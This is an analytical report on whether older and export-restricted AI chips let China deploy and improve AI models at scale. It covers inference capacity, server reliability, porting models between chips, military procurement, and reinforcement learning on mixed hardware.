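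| All chips sold before 2026 | 20 | 100% | 38% |

The sales estimates start in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for other companies. They therefore omit the V100 and the first two years of A100 sales, but adding these would hardly change the shares, because the world had far less computing power then.

Chip generations have also lost their share of cumulative computing power faster than they used to. In an earlier analysis of Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI found that older generations tended to fall below half of the company's total about four years after their introduction. By the newer sales estimates, Hopper chips took about three years.

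Old chips seem to make up a smaller share of the world's capacity to run agents than of its arithmetic capacity, which is what H100-equivalents measure. One might expect the opposite, because inference depends more on memory. Epoch's new Inference Performance Index takes account of memory and the links between chips, and by that measure the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Chips more than a year old would then provide at most 22 percent of this capacity, compared with 38 percent of the arithmetic.

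A state can't easily buy old chips either. Five large American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for several years. The high rental prices of A100s also suggest that few owners have idle ones to sell.

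### What China could run on its old chips

Epoch estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including China's own chips. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which would make that total about two million. The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the total is uncertain too.

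Epoch's sales figures allow a rough estimate of the Chinese stockpiles of A100s, A800s and H800s that Somala mentions. Nvidia sold about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, nearly all of them to China. If China also bought about a quarter of the A100s that Nvidia sold in the first nine months of 2022, in line with its share of the company's revenue before the controls, that adds 150,000 A100s. The stockpile would then total about 200,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of China's total.

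These chips could provide basic chat for a billion people by the fleet formula, or serve about 230 million at OpenAI's ratio of chips to users. They could also run about two million agents with 25,000-token prompts, or 170,000 with 128,000-token prompts and no caching. This capacity supports premise 3 for ordinary chat, translation and document work. But at the end of 2025 the United States had about seventy times this stockpile's computing power, so China could not match American use of agents with its old chips.

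Most of China's computing power comes from newer hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source, not counting smuggled chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of the total. China can't safely rely on the remote chips for national deployment, because the countries that host them can cut off access.

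H100-equivalents understate the H20's value for inference. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s in 2024 and 2025. They count as only 220,000 H100-equivalents, but their combined memory bandwidth equals that of 1.8 million H100s. Measurements from Ant Group and LMSYS suggest that an H20 does a quarter to a third of the work of an H100 on busy services, which would make the stock equivalent to 380,000 to 470,000 H100s. H20s are therefore China's most useful reserve for inference, ahead of its stockpile of older chips.

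### More computing for better answers

Inference capacity affects how good the answers are as well as how many users can be served. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it check its work and try another approach. If it writes 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the answer takes about ten times as much decoding, and more when the KV cache grows large.

The operator can also run the model several times on the same problem and choose the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

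1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and a 99 percent chance in 44 attempts. The attempts can share the prompt's KV cache, so the chips need to run prefill only once.

Extra attempts at a problem help most when software can recognise a correct answer, for example by running tests on a program or checking a formal proof. Otherwise the operator may have to choose the most common answer, which fails if the model usually makes the same mistake. In practice, attempts are also not independent, and extra ones help little with a problem that the model cannot solve.

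Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This is only indirect evidence that inference compute is valuable, because developers also train reasoning models differently.

A state with a tenth of another's inference capacity can serve the same number of users only by using a tenth as much compute per user. It could reserve long reasoning for important work, such as weapons design or scientific research, and give the public quick answers from a small model. Epoch expects a similar split in the world market if demand outruns supply, with prices rising for the best models and everyday users moving to cheaper ones. The number of tokens AI companies process has been growing about tenfold a year, much faster than capacity. More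 efficient models will offset part of the gap, and many of the efficiency improvements can also be used by a state with old chips.

### Can quantity replace quality?

Inference works well on many weaker chips. One user's request does not depend on another's, so ten slow servers can do the work of one fast server without fast links between them. If a chip fails, only the requests on its server must restart, whereas in training the whole run may stop. Somala adds that much of the capacity in China's scattered clusters fell idle, and so became free for inference, when companies that had rushed to train their own models in 2023 gave up.

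Even supporters of strict export controls accept part of this case. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, argues that the performance of large clusters matters, not that of single chips. It estimates that a cluster of B30As, a proposed chip for China with half the performance of Nvidia's B300, would cost only about 20 percent more than a B300 cluster with the same total performance. When a chip is half as fast and correspondingly cheap, buyers can make up the difference with more chips at little extra cost. But an A100 produces only about a sixteenth as much as a Blackwell chip in the fleet table, so matching Blackwell chips with A100s takes much more additional power and space.

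The A100 fleets in the table need about five times as much power as the Blackwell ones. Running a million agents with 128,000-token prompts would take about 470,000 A100 servers, compared with fewer than 3,400 Blackwell racks. China could supply the extra power more easily than most countries, since it has several times as much generating capacity as the United States. IFP reports that Nvidia's best Blackwell servers deliver 2.5 times as much performance per watt as Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips. China could make up for that inefficiency with more power if it had enough of the systems.

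Supply is a harder limit. Epoch AI records no A100 sales after 2023, so the world's stock of them can only shrink. A state that wants more capacity needs newly made chips, and less advanced chips require many of the same scarce inputs as frontier ones. High-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch's *Data Insights*.

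China is especially short of this memory, which limits its ability to make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. IFP projected that China's own memory output in 2026 would be enough for only 275,000 Ascend 910Cs. By Epoch's conversion, these would add about 210,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of what China had at the end of 2025. Huawei has also used memory it stockpiled from South Korean suppliers, so its output can be higher for a time. Epoch still expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory.

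Adding chips also does little to speed up a long chain of reasoning, because each token depends on the ones before it. At 35 tokens a second, 50,000 tokens of reasoning take 24 minutes, however many other servers the operator has. Splitting the model over more chips helps, but less with each chip added. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a processor for reasoning models, explains that long outputs and tight time limits demand much more memory bandwidth, leave more of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle and raise the energy used per answer. An operator with many old chips can instead run separate attempts in parallel, which suits problems with checkable answers but not tasks in which each step depends on the previous result.

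## Reliability and integration in deployed systems

A state with enough old chips still has to turn them into a service people can depend on. The fourth premise is that neither reliability nor integration into working organisations in itself requires the newest chips. This is largely true of reliability, because spare servers and regular testing can make up for hardware that fails. Integration depends more on who made a chip than on its age, and many delays in military use have nothing to do with chips.

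A reliable service is available when users need it, answers within a predictable time, and gives correct output under heavy load.

### When a server fails

Operators run several copies of a model, known as replicas, and send each request to one that is working. The chips in a replica share every calculation, so one failed chip usually stops the whole replica. The other replicas carry on, but requests on the failed one lose their KV cache. *LUMEN* (2026) describes two basic remedies. The surviving servers can either redo the prefill or load a saved copy of the cache from a neighbouring server. Older chips are slow at prefill, so the first remedy takes longer on them.

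Most interruptions have little to do with the chip. In *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026) followed an Nvidia cluster with about 150 replicas on 918 Blackwell GPUs for 18 weeks. The replicas restarted 5,762 times, or about once every three days each, with a median recovery time of 3.5 minutes. Recovery used 2,967 GPU-hours, about 0.1 percent of the cluster's total. At least 77 percent of the restarts left the GPUs intact, and only three recorded episodes required a GPU reset. *GhostServe* (2026) cites a Microsoft study of 156 severe incidents in which about 60 percent of failures occurred in the serving software, and newer chips would not have prevented those failures.

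Users may not notice a failure if the other replicas have room for the extra requests. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues ran two replicas with more traffic than one could handle, then shut one down. It took 148 seconds to return, and in that time the median wait for a first token rose from 1.3 seconds to about 20, and six requests failed. In a second test, they kept a standby copy of the serving software on the same GPUs, sharing the model's weights. The standby took over in 5.8 seconds, and one request failed. A standby needs 4 to 8 GB of memory on each GPU, which is less than 5 percent of a B200's memory but would be up to a quarter of a V100's.

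An operator who cannot buy replacements may prefer to keep damaged servers running. *FailSafe* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) kept an eight-GPU H100 server working with up to three failed GPUs by rebalancing the work among the rest.

### How many spare servers a service needs

Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied a research cluster at the University of Illinois whose GPUs were mostly A100s and A40s, from Nvidia's 2020 generation. The average GPU server was available 99.5 percent of the time, which means about seven minutes of downtime a day.

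Suppose a service needs ten working copies of a model, and each copy fits on one such server. If servers fail independently, the chance that all ten are working is 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1 percent. The service would then be short of capacity for 4.9 percent of the year, or 18 days. With s spare copies, the service has enough capacity as long as no more than s copies are down. If a is the availability of one copy, the chance of that is:

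sum from i = 0 to s of C(10 + s, i) × (1 − a)ⁱ × a^(10 + s − i)

C(10 + s, i) is the number of ways to choose which i copies are down. The table gives the expected time per year with fewer than ten working copies. The last column is for a model too big for one server, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs two A100 servers. A copy of such a model works only when both servers do, so its availability falls to 99.0 percent.

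| Copies installed | One server per copy | Two servers per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 days | 35 days |
| 11 | 12 hours | 45 hours |
| 12 | 14 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 13 | 14 seconds | 3.5 minutes |

With two spare servers, the first service runs short of capacity for only minutes a year. The second service needs three spare copies, or six servers, for a similar result. Old chips with little memory therefore make reliability more expensive, even if each old server is as dependable as a new one.

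Large services need proportionally fewer spares. By the same formula, a service that needs 100 single-server copies and has five spares would have too few working copies for about nine minutes a year. Cui and colleagues projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to handle GPU failures, and about a quarter of that if availability rose to 99.9 percent.

The formula holds only if failures are independent, but a power cut or a faulty network can stop every server at once. The Illinois cluster had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, none of them caused by GPU errors. Networks caused three, file systems two, maintenance two and a tornado one. A second site protects against most of these, and it can use old chips too.

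### Chips that give wrong answers

Meta (2025) puts the rate of silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns wrong numbers without warning, at about one fault per thousand devices. The 63,000 A100s estimated in the last section for a national chat service would then include about 63 faulty chips. In serving, a fault affects only the requests that the chip handles, but a busy chip can give wrong answers to thousands of people. Meta adds that the errors can cause a system to break its privacy and integrity rules.

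Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured the effect by flipping single bits while three small language models answered 13 sets of test questions. Average accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5 points on mathematics and code. Errors in the arithmetic harmed multiple-choice answers most when they occurred as the model produced its first token, which often determines the answer. Flipped bits in the stored weights did more damage to long answers, because they affected every later token. These losses assume one error per question, but random errors are much rarer in practice, so their effect on a whole service is tiny. A chip with a permanent defect is more dangerous because it may repeat the same mistake. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), the share of abnormal runs rose from 21.7 percent with one injected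 fault to 85.6 percent with eight.

Ageing is the best reason to think old chips may be less reliable than new ones. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs from a large production cluster and found that silent errors often begin only after a chip has been in use for some time. Standard tests missed more than 60 percent of defective chips, because many errors appear only with particular data. *GATE* (2025) cites a study of the Titan supercomputer, whose GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. Replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer, so a weakness in the first batch may explain more of the failures than age does. None of these studies shows how the rate of silent errors changes in a chip's fifth or eighth year.

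Operators can limit the damage by testing more often. Meta runs dedicated tests across its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days and shorter ones alongside normal work. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* describes continuous checks that found 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training and slowed the work by less than 1 percent. At that rate, the 63,000-chip fleet would develop a new fault about every two days. For serving, Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results, which adds little compute. For an important decision, an operator can run the whole request on two servers, which doubles the compute.

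### Moving a model to another kind of chip

Integration connects a model to an organisation's software, data, networks and procedures. It starts with getting the model to run correctly on the available chips. An old Nvidia chip has an advantage here over a new chip from another company because it still runs programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. However, the latest kernels may not support the old chip.

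Developers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, and that code needs few changes to run on a new chip. Most of the work is in the software layers below it. Engineers need a kernel for each operation, including attention, matrix multiplication and the routing of tokens to experts. If the chip's supplier does not provide one, they have to write it or use a slower general version. They also have to replace the library that moves data between chips and retune the system, because the best batch size and the best way to split the model depend on the chip's memory and its links to other chips.

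If a model's weights are in an 8-bit floating-point format that the new chip lacks, engineers convert them to 16 bits, which doubles the memory they take up, or to 8-bit integers, which can reduce accuracy. Even when both chips use the same format, their results can differ because chips add numbers in different orders and round after each step. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, cannot represent 257, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256 after rounding, and adding another 1 still gives 256. But adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. Chips usually add at higher precision, which makes the differences smaller but does not remove them. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

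Engineers therefore can't require both systems to produce identical text. They check that each layer's outputs on the two systems differ by no more than a set tolerance, then run benchmarks on both, and finally send a small share of real traffic to the new system. Agents need further tests, because one badly formatted command can stop a task.

These tests can miss serious faults even at a leading developer. Anthropic serves its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for the same quality on all three. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how a difference in precision caused its TPU system to occasionally drop the most likely token. Claude calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits, so the token ranked most likely could differ between steps.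 When engineers corrected this in August 2025, they removed an earlier workaround and exposed a second fault, which sometimes returned completely wrong candidates, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and user complaints helped to reveal it.

The TPUs were modern, so age did not cause the problem. A state that combines old Nvidia GPUs, chips with performance reduced to meet export rules, and domestic accelerators would have to do this testing for each type and repeat it whenever the model or software changes. Large companies can manage that, as DeepSeek has on Huawei's Ascend chips, but a ministry or an army would probably have to depend on a supplier.

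### Three military settings

Integration is hard for armed forces because they keep data on closed networks, which an enemy may attack just when they are needed. Procurement notices from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, give some idea of which chips it wants, but not of what it received or whether the systems worked.

The first setting is a large model in a secure data centre. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 to use with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. At 16 bits per parameter, the two models need 204 GB of memory, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB. The laboratory evidently wanted much more than the minimum, perhaps to adapt the models or to run many simulations. Another unit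 asked for a server with H20s. A third, in 2024, wanted supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide V100s or A100s, so at least one military buyer was still willing to pay for the V100, a chip from 2017.

The PLA also buys domestic hardware for its data centres. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that 100 Trust, a private company whose servers mainly use Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend accelerators, has won defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi. Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, also found that PLA affiliates sought and used Huawei chips, but could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

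Procurement causes some of the delay. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government records and found that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop purchases. Buyers used intermediaries and shell companies, and American chips were often disguised in the records as part of "domestic" servers. Connecting the data takes further work. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) found PLA requests for ways to move data across different networks, and noted that hardware and message formats differ between military platforms. American forces have similar integration problems without the chip shortage. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, but a model still needs security approval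 and access to the right data before it can work on a classified network.

Power, weight and the lack of a dependable network limit AI on a drone or vehicle. An earlier CSET study suggested that the PLA might put AI on the platforms themselves to compensate for vulnerabilities in its own networks. Old data-centre chips are of little use for this because they draw too much power. At its maximum of 300 watts, a V100 would drain a 100 watt-hour battery in 20 minutes, even without the motors running. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a module for robots and vehicles, draws 15 to 60 watts and has 64 GB of memory with a bandwidth of about 0.2 TB/s. It can hold an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and generate at most about 50 tokens a second. Such a module must be efficient, but it doesn't need the memory or fast links of a frontier chip.

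Chinese military researchers cited by Jamestown say that DeepSeek's models can run on Huawei's Ascend processors and Kirin phone chips, and are small enough for drones. Others, from an artillery and air defence academy, consider R1 too large for small platforms and recommend the "more compact" V3. That advice is wrong if it refers to the full models, because both have 671 billion parameters and would need about 336 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. Only a much smaller model would fit on a drone. More convincingly, the researchers also report variable response times, tests too small to support firm conclusions, and unstable outputs, including over-aggressive choices of target. A faster chip could shorten response times, but developers would still have to show that a weapon chooses its targets correctly.

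The third setting is an office tool on an existing server. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract information, answer questions and write documents, along with some image and flight-path analysis. A 32-billion-parameter model could do much of the text work, and at 4 bits its weights take up 16 GB, which fits on one 32 GB V100. Most of the work lies in deciding which documents the model may read, keeping users from seeing files they are not cleared for, and teaching staff to check the answers. Jamestown finds that Chinese police use DeepSeek mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks, and that more ambitious uses are still pilots. The Pentagon instead launched GenAI.mil for office work in December 2025, with a government version of Google's Gemini. Staff use it through a browser, so their bases need no accelerators, but the staff need a network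 connection.

### Organisations or chip supply

Hsu's view that deployment depends on scale, reliability and integration more than on the best processor fits the office tool well and the drone fairly well. It also gets some support from Probasco and colleagues, who examined more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. Most of those they reviewed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was still experimenting. Many required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes new companies. More chips would not remove that rule or connect incompatible networks.

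The opposing view is that chip supply limits how much an organisation can deploy, however well it works. McFaul and Bresnick argue that greater access to American chips would probably strengthen China's military AI, and they point to hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. Beijing wants its forces to buy Chinese chips, so units that request Nvidia chips must see some benefit in them, though that benefit could be familiar software as much as speed.

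The known quantities are too small to show that the military has reached such a ceiling. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, enough to fill seven eight-chip servers, in six and a half months for about $1.7 million. Public records miss classified purchases, so the real total could be much higher, but China as a whole has the equivalent of about two million H100s. By the last section's estimate, routine chat for two million soldiers would take only about 1,300 A100s. If the PLA is short of chips for such work, the likely reasons are how China allocates them and which ones the army is allowed to buy.

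Agents could change this. The last section's highest estimate was that a million agents would need about 1.2 million H100s, or some 60 percent of China's total computing power. An organisation that learned to use agents well would reach the limit of its chips sooner than one that still used AI to draft memos. More chips can also speed up integration, because coding agents can write some of the kernels, tests and connecting software that now take engineers months. This would be easier for a state with plenty of computing power, since a state with little would have to take the capacity away from its users.

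## When training itself consists of running the model

The argument's fifth premise is that training and deployment are separable, so a state can be weak in one and strong in the other. This is largely true of pre-training but not of reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating text, as it does in deployment. Chips that are good at inference can generate that text, produce training data, and run AI agents that do AI research. But a developer still needs a tightly linked cluster for pre-training and for updating the weights.

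### One step of reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning run repeats a cycle of four stages, often hundreds of times:

1. The model attempts a batch of problems. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, use 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, which makes 8,192 rollouts.
2. A checker scores each rollout. It may run tests on a program, compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or ask another model for a judgment.
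3. The training software passes the rollouts through the model again, forwards and backwards, and adjusts the weights so that successful behaviour becomes more likely.
4. The new weights go to the chips that generate rollouts.

A common method, group relative policy optimisation, compares attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

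If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failed ones. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

The first stage, generating rollouts, is inference and uses the same prefill and decode steps as serving a user's request. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so rollouts account for about a quarter of the arithmetic. They take a larger share of the time because decode leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. If chips use 10 percent of that capacity when generating and 35 percent when training, rollouts take 54 percent of the time.

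The measured share of training time spent running the model varies with the task. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that rollouts took 91 percent of the time for a mathematics model and 84 percent for a coding model, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to fix software on 32 H800s. Generation took 54 percent of an average step of 366 seconds, and the weight update took 23 percent. Another 15 percent was spent starting the isolated environments in which the agent runs code. These environments run on ordinary processors, so better accelerators would not speed them up. In *OrchestrRL* (2026), a test system of 72 H800s used 40 for generation and 32 for training.

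### Generating rollouts on separate chips

Many earlier systems used the same chips to generate rollouts and update the weights, alternating between the two. Newer ones often give each job its own chips and run both at the same time. This is practical because the two groups of chips exchange little data. A batch of 8,192 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each is about 0.3 GB at four bytes per token. The chips that update the weights must exchange gradients constantly, but separate copies of the model can generate rollouts without communicating with each other.

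Rollout chips also need less memory. *CTRL* (2026) gives an example in which the training state, split across four GPUs, needs 30.5 GiB on each, but the cards have only 24 GiB. The total is about what an 8-billion-parameter model needs at 16 bytes per parameter. To generate rollouts, the same model needs only 16 GB for its weights, plus room for the KV cache. *CTRL* keeps the training state in the server's main memory so that small cards can handle both training and rollouts.

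The largest transfer is the new weights. Gao and colleagues measured 9.4 seconds to send a 32-billion-parameter model between clusters on a fast InfiniBand network and 29.6 seconds on Ethernet. In *StreamRL*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sent a 72-billion-parameter model to another data centre in under ten seconds, less than 2 percent of the time for one step. Larger models need faster links. At 20 gigabits per second, the speed of the link between Li and colleagues' clusters, sending DeepSeek-V3's weights would take nine minutes in 16-bit format, or half that in 8-bit. Each remote site needs to receive only one copy, which it can distribute over its own network.

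### Stale weights and slow rollouts

If generation continues during an update, some rollouts come from an older version of the model, though training would ideally use rollouts from the current one. Training software can partly correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the version that generated it. The correction becomes less reliable as the two versions diverge, so developers limit how old a rollout may be.

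A small delay seems harmless. Li and colleagues found that rewards rose almost identically over 30 updates whether the rollouts came from the current version of the model or the previous one, though this was a short test on a model with only 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also limited rollouts to one version old, which they considered the best balance between speed and stability.

This limit is a problem for slow chips. With an update every six minutes and a limit of one version, a rollout has at most twelve minutes to finish. A chip that generates 50 tokens a second can complete 32,000 tokens in that time, but one that generates 20 needs 27 minutes. According to *Prorsa* (2026), rollouts that miss the limit are dropped, which wastes the compute spent on them. Adding slow chips would produce more rollouts but would not finish a long one any sooner.

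Gao and colleagues' system lets an unfinished rollout continue after an update, but it has to rebuild the KV cache with the new weights. This rebuilding is prefill, which older chips and the H20 do poorly. For the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model used earlier, with each chip's memory full of 32,000-token rollouts, rebuilding the caches would take at least 12 seconds on an H100, 37 on an A100 and 143 on an H20. The H20 would spend 40 percent of a six-minute interval rebuilding caches, partly because its larger memory holds more rollouts.

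Even among identical chips, some finish later than others, because rollouts vary in length. Li and colleagues found that attempts at the same problem could differ tenfold. A synchronous system waits for every rollout before each update, so chips that finish early sit idle. Environments also cause delays, and some of Gao and colleagues' took hundreds of seconds to start. Making every agent wait for the slowest environment at each turn lengthened rollouts by up to 21 percent, so their system lets each agent proceed independently.

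### Experiments with mixed hardware

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest cost comparison in *AReaL-Hex*. They trained models on mathematics with H800s and H20s. The next table uses their costs per token for a 14-billion-parameter model and sets the total on H800s to 100, assuming that the developer trains once on each token generated.

| Chips used | Rollouts | Weight update | Total |
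|---|---|---|---|
| H800 for both | 78 | 22 | 100 |
| H20 for both | 29 | 70 | 99 |
| H20 for rollouts, H800 for updates | 29 | 22 | 51 |

At the rental prices the researchers used, $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20, these costs imply that an H20 generated rollouts about 95 percent as fast as an H800 but updated the weights only a ninth as fast. Running the whole loop still cost no more on H20s than on H800s. But the researchers found that updates scaled poorly across many H20s. Their mixed system trained up to 1.5 times as fast as a system with one type of chip and the same budget, a smaller gain than the table suggests.

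The H20's advantage may not extend to the largest models. In Ant Group and LMSYS's measurements of DeepSeek's model, an H100 server generated text 3.9 times as fast as an H20 server. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as the H100. If it were equally fast, it would be cheaper per token than the H20, because it costs only 2.85 times as much to rent.

Which chip is faster also depends on the task. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. On mathematics problems with fewer than five turns, the H20s took 49 to 79 percent of the H800s' time. On FrozenLake, a game of 20 to 100 turns, the H800s were faster, taking as little as 53 percent of the H20s' time. The agent has to read new input at every turn, so prefill dominates even with prefix caching. As developers train more agents, chips with low arithmetic speed become less useful for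 rollouts. *Prorsa* reports that separating prefill from decode makes agent rollouts 1.11 to 4.05 times as fast. A developer that separates them could reserve its strongest chips for prefill.

Li and colleagues' experiment provides more evidence about weaker chips because they generated rollouts on the BI-V150, from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX, and the A910X, a Huawei Ascend chip, as well as on H800s.

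| | BI-V150 | A910X | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed, 16-bit numbers (trillion FLOP/s) | 96 | 313 | 989 |
| Memory (GB) | 32 | 64 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.35 |
| Cost per hour | $0.22 | $0.67 | $2.00 |
| Bandwidth per dollar of hourly cost (TB/s) | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The BI-V150's specifications are slightly weaker than a V100's, and the A910X's are close to an A100's but with less memory. A pool of 16 BI-V150s and 16 A910Xs, with no H800s, produced the most tokens per dollar when running an 8-billion-parameter model. Adding H800s raised total output and shortened the slowest rollouts, because the scheduler sent long texts to the H800s and kept large batches of short ones on the cheaper chips. This is good evidence that chips with the specifications of a V100 or A100 can contribute to reinforcement learning, at least with small models, although all the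 weight updates still ran on H800s.

Other projects have the same aim. *HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheduler designed to use idle mid-range and previous-generation GPUs. Zhong and colleagues found that generating rollouts on cheaper inference chips in another data centre raised output per unit of cost by up to a third. Alibaba also trains this way. It ran Gao and colleagues' system for a week on more than 3,000 GPUs to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for Qoder, its coding product.

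### Synthetic data

Developers also use models to write training text for other models. Somala describes a cycle in which a reasoning model writes high-quality examples, the developer trains a base model on them, and the improved base becomes a better reasoning model. He gives no measurements of how much each round improves the model.

Generating synthetic data has looser hardware requirements than generating rollouts. The model that writes the data doesn't change during generation, so its output never becomes stale and the chips don't need new weights. The chips can be slow, spread across different places, or used to serve users for part of the day.

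Generating synthetic data also takes a modest amount of hardware. At the speed Ant Group measured for DeepSeek's model, an H20 generates about 710 tokens a second, so roughly 530 H20s could generate a trillion tokens in a month, using 390,000 chip-hours. Training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on those tokens would take about 180,000 H800-hours. The developer would need more H20s if it rejected most of the text, as it might when keeping only checked solutions. Chips are therefore unlikely to be the main limit on synthetic data for China, which has bought about 1.5 million H20s. Quality is a harder problem, since a model's own text can repeat its mistakes unless something else filters them out.

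### AI agents that do AI research

Research agents write code, run experiments and analyse the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices. At $25 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.7, that would buy 96 million tokens, about what 32 agents would write running around the clock at 35 tokens a second. The true number is probably lower, because AI companies also charge for the text agents read. The conversion is also rough because OpenAI's own prices differ.

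A thousand researchers would then keep up to about 32,000 such agents busy. By the earlier estimate, China's stockpile of A100s, A800s and H800s could run between 170,000 and two million agents, depending on how much they read, so it could support a large laboratory's present use. That may not last. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimates recent growth from the value of the agents' work at list prices. After three more doublings, the thousand researchers could use more agents than the lower estimate for the whole stockpile.

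These agents may already be speeding up development considerably. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI models, and concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic has said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

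But the agents also need chips for their experiments. Somala accepts that automated research takes training compute as well as inference. Epoch AI found that experiments already took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. A state with many inference chips and few good training chips could generate ideas faster than it could test them. Agents might reduce the problem by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones, but some results appear only at large scale.

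### Do inference chips help build frontier models?

Somala and IFP conclude from these uses that selling chips that are good at inference to China helps it build frontier models as well as run them. IFP concedes that the H20 is "not particularly fast" for training, but says the rules were written when inference mattered little to development.

The experiments support the conclusion for rollouts, but the size of the benefit depends on how much of a model's training is reinforcement learning. Suppose that, on good training chips, pre-training takes P chip-hours, reinforcement learning takes R, and rollouts take a share r of R. Moving all the rollouts elsewhere then frees this share of the good chips:

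r × R ÷ (P + R)

With the measured values of r, from 54 to 91 percent, this figure is 5 to 8 percent if reinforcement learning takes a tenth as long as pre-training, and 27 to 46 percent if they take equally long. Few developers publish the ratio of reinforcement learning time to pre-training time, so the benefit to a frontier developer could be small or very large. Either way, the developer still has to pre-train the model on a large cluster and update its weights on chips with fast links.

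A state can avoid pre-training by starting from a published model, and the remaining reinforcement learning loop could need little hardware. With DeepSeek-V3, for example, 512 A100s running at 35 percent of their rated speed would take about five and a half minutes to update the model on 8,192 rollouts of 10,000 tokens. About 350 H20s could generate the next batch in the same time, so a thousand updates would take about four days. Real runs would be slower because of stragglers and long prompts. The leading developers can also do far larger runs. The result would depend on the published model too, since a model learns little from reinforcement learning on problems it never solves.

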